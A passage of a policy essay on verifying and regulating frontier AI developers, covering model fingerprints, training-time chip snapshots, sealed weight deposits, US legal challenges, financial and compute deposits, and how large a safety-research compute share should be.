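A fingerprint can prove that the deployed model is the one that was tested, but not that the test was any good. Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of private data. They found that the certificate can mislead even when the cryptography works as intended.

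The main weakness is that, in many schemes, the company sees the test data before it commits to a model, so it can build one that does well on those examples and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99 per cent accurate scored below 30 per cent on new examples from the same source. Statistical tests that compare the training data with the test data don't reliably detect this. Of nine published schemes, three were vulnerable, and three more would be if they used public test data, as their designers seem to intend.

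The proposed remedy is to make the company commit to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data, and doesn't reuse examples the company has already seen. A register could easily enforce this by time-stamping every fingerprint and barring testers from revealing questions before the time-stamp. Writing new questions is harder, because experts on biological weapons can't produce a new test every week, and each test becomes less useful once a developer has seen it.

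The worked examples use decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, although other kinds of model proved vulnerable too. The 30 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to frontier models, but the warning about known tests still applies. Fresh questions are only a partial remedy, because the attack on privacy certificates needed no knowledge of test data and an honest test can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

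### Fingerprints taken during training

A fingerprint of the finished model doesn't show how the developer trained it or whether the developer has other, undeclared models. Shavit (2023) proposes collecting fingerprints during training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, and that piece changes constantly as the model learns.

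1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it, copies its piece of the weights to the developer's own storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The chip keeps the hash or sends it, signed, to a trusted server.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with its settings, the data in order, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the whole model. It gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
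3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it. On a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they repeat a few segments of the training and check that the results come out close to the recorded checkpoints.
5. On the same cluster, the inspectors check the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

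Inspectors never see the raw weights or data, and they need to visit surprisingly few chips. The chance that one sampled chip holds evidence of a given run is:

q = share of the chips used in the run × (1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days covered))

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly runs 4,000 of them at full speed for a year, which is enough for about 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors check the last 30 days of snapshots. The probability that a randomly chosen chip has a snapshot from the secret run is then q = 0.04 × (1 − e^(−3)) = 0.038. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to sample ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.038), or about 60 chips over the year. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would occupy 10,000 chips, and about 23 samples would be enough.

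Small runs are much harder to find. Shavit estimates that catching a run the size of GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require about 24,000 samples a year from the same 100,000 chips. To catch a 10^25 FLOP run among ten million chips worldwide, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 a year. If each inspector sampled 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Only snapshots taken after a run has passed the legal limit count as evidence, so these estimates apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. An authority that wants to catch smaller breaches can set its detection level at half the legal limit.

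Several parts of the scheme don't exist yet. Shavit leaves open how to detect a faked training transcript reliably, and existing methods for a similar but easier problem have failed against determined cheats. Having the developer commit to its data before training would help, but in some reinforcement learning the model generates the data during training. AI training is also hard to distinguish on the chip from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. Checking takes a lot of compute too. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about 29 days at 40 per cent of peak throughput.

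### Inspecting weights where they are

Under the inspection design, the developer keeps the weights and lets officials or auditors test them on its premises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including model internals, with safeguards borrowed from other industries. For example, only a few members of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

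One auditing framework defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the framework recommends the next as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An inspector therefore still relies partly on the developer's word that the machine being inspected holds the right model, which a filed fingerprint would let the inspector verify.

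Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They would have findings lapse automatically once an important assumption fails. Linking each finding to a fingerprint would simplify part of this, because the finding would lapse for any server running different weights.

Inspection after an incident works only if the weights still exist, so the law has to forbid developers to delete them. The law could apply the five-year period that New York sets for unredacted documents to every deployed model. A dishonest developer could still destroy the evidence and accept the fine, and a bankrupt one might stop paying for storage. These cases are the best argument for keeping a copy outside the developer's control.

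### A sealed copy

The developer can deposit a copy of the weights without letting the custodian use them. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key among several parties, using a standard method called secret sharing. In a three-of-five arrangement, any three holders can rebuild the key, but two holders together learn nothing about it. The holders might be the developer, the regulator, a court, a technical institute and an insurer.

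Someone has to check the contents before they are sealed, because otherwise a developer could deposit two terabytes of random numbers. The simplest way is to fingerprint and encrypt the weights in one session on a trusted machine, with a witness who compares the fingerprint with the one in the register.

Dividing the key protects against both theft and accidents. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the holders are independent and a thief has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining any one holder's share. The chance of obtaining three or more is then about 0.1 per cent. If each holder has a 90 per cent chance of being available on a given day, at least three will be available 99 per cent of the time. The calculation does not hold when one body controls several holders.

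A Chinese system for identifying AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, has the same weakness. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one government agency holds the verified identities and another holds the links between identities and agents. Neither agency can trace an agent to a person on its own, but a state that compels both can. The article was written by people at organisations involved in the system and describes it before its launch, so there is no record of how well the separation works in practice. He, Shan and colleagues point out that cryptographic key-sharing fails in the same way if every holder is in one jurisdiction. They think that dividing knowledge between agencies at least leaves a procedural record when a government compels disclosure.

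To prevent a government from opening the deposit alone, a designer could give shares of the key to holders in other countries. But with two domestic and three foreign holders, the government would need foreign help even in an emergency. For most regimes, it seems better to require a court's share in every case and to publish the number of openings each year.

### Storage is cheap and security isn't

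A full copy is easy to store. For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters at two bytes each:

1.05 × 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10^12 bytes = 2.1 terabytes

Disk space for one 2.1-terabyte set of weights costs $42 at an illustrative $20 per terabyte. A custodian that took four versions a year from each of ten developers would collect 84 terabytes a year, which fits on five 20-terabyte drives. Checkpoints from which training can resume are larger, because common training methods also store two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes each, these averages add 8.4 terabytes per checkpoint. Storing a hundred such checkpoints would take about 1,050 terabytes and cost $21,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

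The weights are hard to protect because they are so small. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send all 2.1 terabytes out of the building in 28 minutes. If the custodian limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 24 days, and guards would have a decent chance of noticing it. Keeping the copy on a machine with no network connection would be even safer, but somebody could still walk out with a drive.

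Running the model takes more hardware than storing it. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 27 of them. A custodian that tests deposits therefore needs a secure cluster, trained staff and a way to move weights between the vault and the cluster. A custodian that keeps the copy sealed can defer most of that expense until somebody needs to open it.

### Updates and checkpoints

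Developers change their models often, so it makes sense to require less than a full deposit for small changes. Requiring a full deposit for every change would produce many nearly identical copies, while requiring one only for the first release would soon leave the custodian with a model that nobody uses.

| Version | What the developer files or keeps |
|---|---|
| Weights at the end of the original training run | Fingerprint and a sealed copy |
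| Major release, to customers or inside the company | Fingerprint and a sealed copy |
| Minor update or lower-precision version | Fingerprint, the parent's fingerprint and the dates of use |
| Checkpoint that nobody deploys | Nothing filed; the developer keeps it for a fixed period |
| Any version involved in a serious incident | A sealed copy within days |

The boundary between major and minor updates will cause disputes. A size test, such as the share of training compute used for the change, is easy to apply but misses changes that use little compute but have large effects, such as removing a model's safeguards. The rule should therefore also treat a version as major if it does noticeably better on tests of dangerous abilities or refuses fewer harmful requests.

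Some unreleased checkpoints matter too. The weights from before safety training may be more capable of harm than the released version, and investigators might want them to find out when a dangerous behaviour first appeared. Because thieves would also want these weights most, a reasonable compromise is to have the developer preserve them rather than deposit them.

### What libraries and software buyers already do

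Many countries make publishers deposit their works with a national library. *Digital Legal Deposit in Selected Jurisdictions* (Roudik, Buchanan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the rules for digital works in 15 countries, 13 of which made deposit compulsory. Publishers had one week to deposit a work in Canada and Germany, 20 days in New Zealand and up to a month in Australia and the United Kingdom. China required a copy of an electronic work before publication. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea allowed publishers to recover their expenses. Letting AI developers do the same would be a cheap way to soften their opposition.

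Constant updates are a problem for library deposit too. French deposit law covers software and databases, but the Dutch national library doesn't collect apps, games or databases because they change so often. Australia's rules cover a new edition if it contains additions or changes that weren't in any earlier edition. Under that test, almost every update to a model's weights would require a new deposit.

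The comparison with library deposit weakens after that, because libraries preserve works already sold to the public and want people to read them, while a weight custodian would hold secrets that almost nobody should see. Library deposit also usually begins at publication and often excludes works for a limited audience, so a rule copied from it would miss models that a developer uses only internally.

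Source-code escrow is closer in this respect. A company that depends on a supplier's software may ask the supplier to deposit its source code, the human-readable version of the program, with a neutral agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if, for instance, the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The contract names the events that trigger a release, and a weight deposit needs an equally specific list. Customers have also learned that a deposit can be useless if files are missing. Weights can't be used without the code that runs them and the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The Senate bill sensibly lists the system's implementation along with its weights.

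Both parties to a software escrow want the sale to go through, whereas an AI developer would gain little from a compulsory deposit. The nearest voluntary practice is Anthropic's promise, made in November 2025, to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This would preserve an important piece of evidence after a model is withdrawn from sale. But Anthropic remains the only custodian, outsiders have no right to inspect the weights, and the promise would lapse if the company ceased to exist.

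### Theft, and use by the state

Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of getting a model from its developer. If the custodian's copy adds an independent 2 per cent chance, the combined chance is 6.9 per cent. A central vault also concentrates the risk, because one break-in could expose every developer's models at once, and nobody can call back stolen weights.

A vault has some advantages over a developer. It serves no customers, so it can keep the weights offline, while the developer has to load them onto many connected machines. The vault's staff also rarely need to handle the weights. If the weights are encrypted with a divided key, a thief who takes the drive still has to obtain several shares of the key. These precautions might bring the added risk well below 2 per cent, but this is unproven, and a regulator that can't hire people to read its filings is unlikely to be able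 to guard a vault against foreign intelligence services. Until a custodian has shown that it can protect less valuable models, regulators could get most of the evidence with much less exposure from fingerprints, a duty to preserve weights and on-site inspection.

The custodian's own government might also be tempted to misuse the deposited model. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to an intelligence agency, and one that does ordinary work well could save a ministry a great deal of money. The law can limit a deposit to investigations and make other uses a crime, but a later legislature can change the law, and secret uses may never reach a court. A private custodian helps only if the government can't order it to hand over the copy. For those who consider this the main danger, inspection on the developer's premises is the better option because it leaves the state with no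 copy to misuse.

### Challenges in American courts

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The most relevant decision on deposits is the D.C. Circuit's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023). In 2018, the Copyright Office demanded copies of 341 books from Valancourt, a small publisher in Virginia, and threatened fines if it refused. The office later reduced the demand to 240 books. The court held that this was an unconstitutional taking, even though Valancourt could have paid a fine instead of handing over the books. Copyright arises automatically once an author writes a work down, so the publisher got nothing in return for its books.

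The D.C. Circuit contrasted two Supreme Court cases. In *Monsanto*, the government could require a company to disclose trade secrets as a condition of registering a pesticide, because permission to sell a dangerous chemical was a valuable benefit. In *Horne*, it could not demand part of a farmer's raisin crop in exchange for the right to sell the rest, because farmers already had that right. A dispute over weight deposits would probably depend on whether permission to sell a frontier model is a government benefit or a right developers already have. Developers would say that they have always been free to sell software. A legislature could improve its chances of defending a deposit requirement by setting out evidence that frontier models are dangerous and making deposit an explicit condition of registration.

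Another possibility is to make deposit voluntary and reward it. The Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* distinguishes mandatory deposit from the permissive deposit that accompanies optional copyright registration. Authors who register gain the right to sue infringers, among other benefits. Similarly, a developer might deposit its weights in return for eligibility for government contracts or some protection from liability. The programme would miss developers that didn't want the benefit, and they could be the ones the authority worries about most.

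The publisher's case concerned physical books, and the court declined to rule on electronic copies. A developer that deposits a copy of its weights still has the original, which helps the government argue that the deposit isn't a taking. But the weights are valuable largely because rivals don't have them, and *Monsanto* treated trade secrets as property. Even if a court found a taking, the government could keep the programme by compensating developers. Compensation might be small if the copy stayed secret, but if it leaked, the developer could claim a loss of billions. A fingerprint raises much less of a problem, since nobody can use it to reconstruct or run the model.

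Free speech is a less certain ground for challenging a deposit requirement. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on a non-binding appeals court decision in the *Bernstein* litigation over encryption software, which distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. Both articles deal with rules that require approval. A deposit requirement is easier to defend because the developer can still publish whatever it likes. In the book case, the trial court found that the deposit duty didn't burden speech, and the appeals court didn't decide the question.

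### A small public model instead

Some benefits of outside scrutiny might be available without access to the original weights. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of its model, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, within one to three months of deployment. The developer would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, distil it from the large model, and release it under an open licence. An analog of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would have roughly 5 to 53 billion parameters.

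The cost of an analog is low. The proposal estimates about $93,000 for one with 8 billion parameters, mostly for training it from scratch at Amazon's cloud prices. If cost rises in proportion to size, the largest permitted analog of the same model would cost around $600,000.

The case for analogs depends on whether what researchers learn from a small model applies to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work for the AI company Martian, cite experiments with steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers found a vector that suppressed a planted harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The behaviour fell from nearly 100 per cent of trials to under 5 per cent. In other work, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters also worked in one with 8 billion.

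In these experiments the larger model had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller one. Under the proposal, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works across such a gap, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in the frontier model. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the developer trained the analog on the same data and didn't sanitize it for publication. The kind of training transcript Shavit describes could help.

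Analogs suit research better than enforcement. Investigators who want to know why a particular model helped an attacker need the version the attacker used, and they can't learn from a public analog whether the developer switched models after testing. A distilled model may also inherit dangerous knowledge, and Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before each release. Publishing an analog may not avoid the constitutional problem either, because the developer would have to give a working model to everyone, including its competitors, instead of depositing one confidentially.

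## Setting the size of a deposit of money or compute

A deposited copy of a model gives investigators evidence after something has gone wrong, whereas a deposit of money or compute is meant to change what the developer does beforehand. It won't do that if it is too small. None of the AI laws described so far requires a deposit of money or compute, so the designer of a regime must work out the amount without an established figure to copy.

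### When breaking the rule stops paying

Suppose a rule requires a developer to finish safety tests before releasing a model. The developer could start selling the model three months early by skipping the tests. If the model would bring in $2 billion a year and 40 per cent of that is profit, the breach is worth $2 billion × 0.25 × 0.4 = $200 million.

Call this gain G. The authority detects and punishes a breach with probability p, and wrongly punishes a developer that complied with probability q. Either way, the punished developer loses its deposit D and pays a fine F. A developer that breaks the rule can expect G − p(D + F), while one that complies can expect −q(D + F). Complying is at least as profitable as cheating when:

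(p − q)(D + F) ≥ G

The $400 million deposit in the first section's example applies when there is no fine and no wrongful punishment. If G is instead $200 million, p is 0.5, q is 0.05 and F is $3 million, dividing G by p − q (0.45) gives $444 million. Subtracting F means the deposit has to be about $441 million. If the developer could otherwise earn 8 per cent on that money, tying it up costs about $35 million a year.

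A developer that may wrongfully lose its deposit even if it complies has less reason to comply. The table gives the deposit needed for the same gain and fine.

| Chance of punishing a real breach | No wrongful punishment | 5% wrongful | 15% wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $797 million | $997 million | $1,997 million |
| 50% | $397 million | $441 million | $568 million |
| 75% | $264 million | $283 million | $330 million |

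Punishing compliant developers by mistake weakens deterrence most when the authority catches few real breaches. If a developer is equally likely to be punished whether or not it breaks the rules (p = q), no deposit is large enough to deter it.

Improving detection usually costs less than requiring a larger deposit. With q at 5 per cent, raising p from 25 to 50 per cent cuts the deposit by $556 million and saves each developer about $44 million a year at 8 per cent. Ten developers would save $444 million a year, many times New York's reported budget for carrying out the RAISE Act. An authority could therefore spend a good deal on inspectors and still leave developers better off.

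A deposit deters less when forfeiture is delayed. If the developer profits now but loses the deposit three years later, the required deposit rises to $557 million at the same 8 per cent discount rate. Crediting interest to the account, and taking the interest too if the developer forfeits, would offset some of this increase and make the deposit less expensive for honest developers. At 4 per cent interest, the yearly cost of holding a $441 million deposit falls to about $18 million.

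A single deposit may also have to cover several breaches. A developer that skips the tests for three models gains $600 million but can lose only one deposit. The rule therefore needs either a separate deposit for each model or checks frequent enough to catch the first breach before the third. After a forfeiture, the developer should have to refill the account before it releases anything else.

All of this assumes a moderate commercial gain. A developer that expected to gain $50 billion by reaching some capability before its rivals would have to post about $111 billion on the same odds. *Demonstrating Restraint* found the same difficulty with escrow between states. A deposit can plausibly deter a developer from skipping a test or filing a false entry, but probably not from breaking a rule when it thinks the whole market is at stake.

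### What a deposit adds to a fine

In the formula, a dollar of deposit and a dollar of fine have the same effect. If a developer is certain to have the money later, a $444 million fine deters it as well as the deposit does, without tying up any capital.

A deposit is useful when the developer might not have the money to pay a fine later. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in the bank faces a $444 million fine. It can't lose more than $100 million, so on the same odds the fine deters only breaches worth less than $45 million, and raising it to a billion dollars wouldn't deter any more. The owners may even prefer to gamble, because they keep the gains if the breach succeeds and creditors share the losses if it fails. With a deposit, the custodian already holds the money and doesn't have to find the company's assets or compete with its other creditors, though the law should state clearly that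 the deposit isn't part of the bankruptcy estate.

Holding the money in advance also shifts power to the authority, because the developer has to sue to recover a forfeited deposit, whereas the state usually has to collect a fine. Wrongful punishment is therefore more damaging, so a deposit regime needs a quick appeal to someone other than the official who ordered the forfeiture.

The fines now in American law are far too small to deter breaches that bring large gains. New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, just enough to count as large, and 0.005 per cent for a leading laboratory with, say, $20 billion. At the odds above, $1 million deters breaches worth up to $450,000, and the $3 million maximum for later violations deters those worth up to $1.35 million. New York's daily penalty for not registering comes to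 $365,000 over a year, which deters gains of up to about $164,000. That may be enough for a duty to fill in a short form, since a developer gains almost nothing by refusing, but it isn't enough for a duty that delays a product, unless lawsuits or lost customers add much more to the cost.

The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover comes to $600 million for the $20 billion company, which at the same odds deters a breach worth up to $270 million. A rich developer that expected to pay the maximum would therefore comply in the worked example without any deposit. If it expected to pay only a quarter of the maximum, the fine would deter gains up to about $68 million. A deposit with a fixed rule for forfeiture would remove some of the uncertainty about the size of the penalty.

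### Keeping small developers in the market

The developers least able to pay a fine later are also the ones a deposit burdens most. A deposit of $441 million is 2.2 per cent of the large company's annual revenue but 88 per cent of the smaller one's. The smaller company probably also pays more for capital. If its investors want a 20 per cent return, the deposit costs it $88 million a year instead of $35 million. A uniform deposit would keep many entrants out, and established companies might well support it for that reason.

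Under the formula, a small company usually needs a smaller deposit because it gains less from a breach. If the gain is 1 per cent of annual revenue, the $20 billion company still has to post $441 million. The $500 million company gains only $5 million, so it needs a deposit of about $8 million, which costs it $1.6 million a year even at 20 per cent.

For a laboratory with little revenue, the deposit could be based on research spending instead, as coverage could. A laboratory with no sales and $1 billion in research spending would post about $19 million if its gain from a breach were 1 per cent of that spending. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the authority would have to estimate the real figure from the delay or expense that each rule causes.

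Developers could also buy a surety bond, in which a financial company promises to pay if the developer forfeits. At an illustrative premium of 2 per cent, $441 million of cover would cost $8.8 million a year. The surety company would investigate the developer before selling the bond, and normally has the right to recover any payment from it. But it would probably demand collateral from a developer with weak finances, which would then have to tie up its own assets, as it would with a deposit. If the developer goes bankrupt, the surety company bears the loss, so the bond protects the state better than it deters the developer.

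### Deposit-refund schemes, bonds and shared liability

Writers have proposed several ways to put money at risk before an AI accident, and other such arrangements have long existed outside AI. They differ most in who loses the money.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who pays | Who receives the money | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy deposit | Failure to show efficient training or use | The developer | The governing body | Rewards efficiency, not safety |
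| Safety deposit | A safety problem within a set period | The developer | The governing body | The developer has a reason to hide problems |
| AI risk bond | A harmful event that the developer defined in advance | Investors | Victims | The developer writes the trigger and loses no principal |
| Catastrophe bond | A measured event, such as a strong earthquake | Investors | Usually the insurer that issued it | The measurement may not match the damage |
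| Shared residual liability | Damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay | The other developers | Victims | Careful developers pay for careless ones |

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which is mainly about trading allowances for computation, sketches two deposits. Before training, a developer would pay an "environmental deposit" in proportion to its energy use, and get part of it back if the training or the finished model proved efficient. A developer would also pay a safety deposit, and get it back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety issues. The paper gives no amounts, periods or definition of a safety issue.

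Deposits of money and compute both follow the model of the refundable bottle deposit. Bornstein and Bedi note that people in Michigan returned 95 per cent of bottles after one year of the scheme. But a shop can see when someone returns a bottle, whereas a safety deposit is refunded if no incident occurs, so a developer could recover it by hiding an incident.

It would be better to refund the deposit for acts a custodian can check, such as filing a fingerprint for every deployed version, preserving the weights and reporting incidents on time. Reporting an accident promptly should then help the developer get its deposit back.

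Bornstein and Bedi want to help academics and small companies compete, but a large safety deposit would make competing harder for these groups. They also mention a loan for model development, which might suit a small developer better, but they don't explain how it would work.

The timing of the refund also matters, because a developer can wait for its money and then break the rule. A custodian can safely return part of the deposit as the gain from a breach shrinks. In the worked example, if a model is a year old and the remaining gain is $80 million, the required deposit falls to $175 million. The custodian could then return $266 million, or about 60 per cent of the original deposit.

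An AI risk bond uses investors' money instead. The developer sells the bond, and a custodian holds the proceeds. If a harmful event defined in the bond occurs, some or all of the money goes to victims. Otherwise investors get it back with interest. Outside auditors would rate the developer, and investors would want more interest for a riskier one. If a safe investment pays 4 per cent and investors see a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, they need at least 6.1 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, they need 15.6 per cent. On a bond of $441 million, the interest above 4 per cent would cost the developer about $9 million a year at the 2 per cent risk and $51 million at the 10 per cent risk.

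This gives the developer a reason to look safe when it sells the bond. After the sale, a breach costs the investors their principal but costs the developer nothing directly, so the bond adds nothing to D in the formula. A developer may also choose a trigger event that is very unlikely to happen. Investors would notice some of these choices, but they would accept low interest on such a bond because their principal is safe. The authority therefore has to set at least a minimum trigger. It could also make the developer cover the first losses, for instance with $441 million of its own money, and investors the next $2 billion.

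The idea is based on catastrophe bonds, which usually run for three to five years and cover natural disasters. Their triggers are often physical measurements, so the issuer gets its money without waiting for a damage assessment. The World Bank's pandemic bonds used triggers based on the number, growth and spread of cases. They paid out about $196 million in spring 2020, after the World Health Organization had already declared a pandemic. AI accidents have no equivalent of wind speed or earthquake magnitude, and a designer who invents one should expect similar delays.

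Shared residual liability requires no money in advance. If one developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers must cover some or all of the rest. Each would therefore have a reason to watch its rivals and press for common standards. But developers may lack the access or the legal right to inspect a rival, and competition law may limit their cooperation. A careful small developer could also go bankrupt because of another company's accident, so each company's share needs a cap.

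### What mines and nuclear power stations post

A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to post reclamation bonds. The bond has to be large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't, so its size depends on the cost of restoration, not on the company's revenue or what it would gain by abandoning the site. The regulator can release up to 60 per cent of the bond after the company has filled and reshaped the site, but keeps some until plants have grown back for several years.

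A similar deposit for AI would cover the cost of winding down a failed laboratory. Somebody would have to guard the weights, preserve the logs, and help customers switch to another model. If that took 20 specialists at $500,000 a year for five years, it would cost $50 million, excluding hardware. This is much less than the $441 million, and it is easier to defend because the authority can itemise it. But it has little to do with deterrence, so an authority that wants the deposit to serve both purposes should calculate the two amounts separately.

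Coal mining also shows the risk of exempting large companies from a deposit. Several states let big producers "self-bond", which meant promising to pay for restoring mined land, backed only by their own finances. In 2015 and 2016 three of the largest went bankrupt with roughly $2 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million against one company that had self-bonded for $411 million there. Leading AI developers look safe today for much the same reasons that these coal companies did when regulators accepted their promises.

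Nuclear liability rules base the amount of cover on victims' losses. In the United States, the operator of a large nuclear plant has to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers together provide about $16 billion. Operators can afford this shared residual liability because it spreads the cost across so many reactors.

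Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If there are five to ten American developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, the same contribution from each would raise between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion. For eight developers to reach $16 billion, each would have to promise $2 billion. Even $16 billion might not cover a catastrophe. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. A deposit that compensates most victims is likely to be many times larger than one that deters most breaches, and beyond some point only a government can pay.

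### Chips as collateral

A developer could post computing power instead of cash, as long as a custodian can take the chips away or restrict their use. At the $30,000 per H100 that Bornstein and Bedi use, matching the $441 million would take about 14,700 chips.

The developer should keep using those chips while the custodian holds the power to cut off access. Locking them in a warehouse would forgo the $257 million a year they could earn at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, more than seven times the yearly cost of the cash deposit. A cloud company already has this power over its customers and could act as custodian, though it may not want to cut off its largest customer. A developer that owns its data centre would need locks on the hardware or an outside operator.

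Chips also lose value. If their resale price falls by 30 per cent a year, the deposit is worth $216 million after two years, and the developer has to add more chips or cash. It may try to post its oldest chips. The rule should therefore require regular valuations of the deposit and specify which types of chip qualify.

The main advantage of chips over cash as a deposit is that seizing them can stop a breach. A developer that expects $50 billion from a forbidden training run won't care much about losing $441 million, but it can't finish the run if the custodian switches off the cluster. This works only if the deposit includes the chips doing the training, because seizing 14,700 spare chips elsewhere wouldn't stop the run. The switch also becomes a target, because anyone who steals control of it could shut down a company and all its customers.

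### Promising a share of compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve a share of compute in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, but kept full control of the chips. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided anything close to that amount and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

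The pledge had no outside auditor and no penalty, so it is hard to say what would have counted as keeping it. It was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20 per cent applied only to the compute secured by mid-2023. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If a company's compute grew at that rate, a fixed block of chips would fall from 20 per cent of the total to 5 per cent after a year and 1.25 per cent after two. A rule should state the share as a fraction of all the compute the developer owns or rents in each quarter.

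*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, gives example figures for a legal version. Frontier developers would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. With that 5 per cent, a developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak could still perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a quarter. That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold in one quarter, but reaching New York's would take about a year and a half.

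Much safety research also makes models more capable, so auditors would struggle to separate the two. The AI Futures Project would instead require developers to publish the code and results of research done with the compute set aside for safety, with approved exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. A developer that used this compute for ordinary capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would then mainly have to check that developers had published the work. Developers could also give the compute to outside safety organisations.

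Publication may make the research less useful, because developers won't want to use their best models and methods in experiments that rivals can read about. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough to do little harm if it all went to capability research. The share would rise to about 25 per cent once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research. The customer share has a loophole, because an outside company could buy computing time, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back to the developer. The proposal would ban developers from buying such data or training on their customers' data.

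### How much safety a larger share buys

Choosing between 5 and 25 per cent requires some idea of what the extra research achieves. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. The developer starts by giving 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

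Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the learning at the starting share happens without any dedicated compute, for example through studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising the share from 5 to 25 per cent speeds up learning by only about 62 per cent. At full speed, the developer has a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of its AI. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The next table shows what happens if compute moves from customers to safety research while the capability share stays at 50 per cent. The loss is measured as the reduction in the discounted value of customer services over the 18 months.

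| Safety share | Customers' share | Services lost | Speed of learning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | None | 1.0 | 75% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 1.36 | 57.7% |
| 30.7% | 19.3% | 34.5% | 1.74 | 40.9% |
| 45.7% | 4.3% | 69.1% | 2.01 | 31.2% |

The first ten points of extra safety share reduce the risk by about 17 percentage points. The last 15 points reduce it by less than 10 and cost customers far more.

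The timing of the share matters as much as its size. A developer could put 25.8 per cent of its compute into safety early on, then return to 5 per cent once capability is 30 per cent of the way to its endpoint, with the same loss of services as under the 14.8 per cent share. This lowers the risk to 52.1 per cent. Adjusting the share more often, starting above a third, lowers it to 51 per cent. Acting early works better because the knowledge gained protects all later development, and because each unit of customers' compute is worth less while models are weaker.

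This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice to start low and increase the share later. The disagreement is mostly about enforcement. Gan assumes an authority can see how the developer uses its compute and make the developer keep to the shares, while the AI Futures Project expects auditors to need practice. One way to satisfy both is for auditors to practise with the 5 per cent share well before the dangerous period, so the authority can impose a large share when that period begins.

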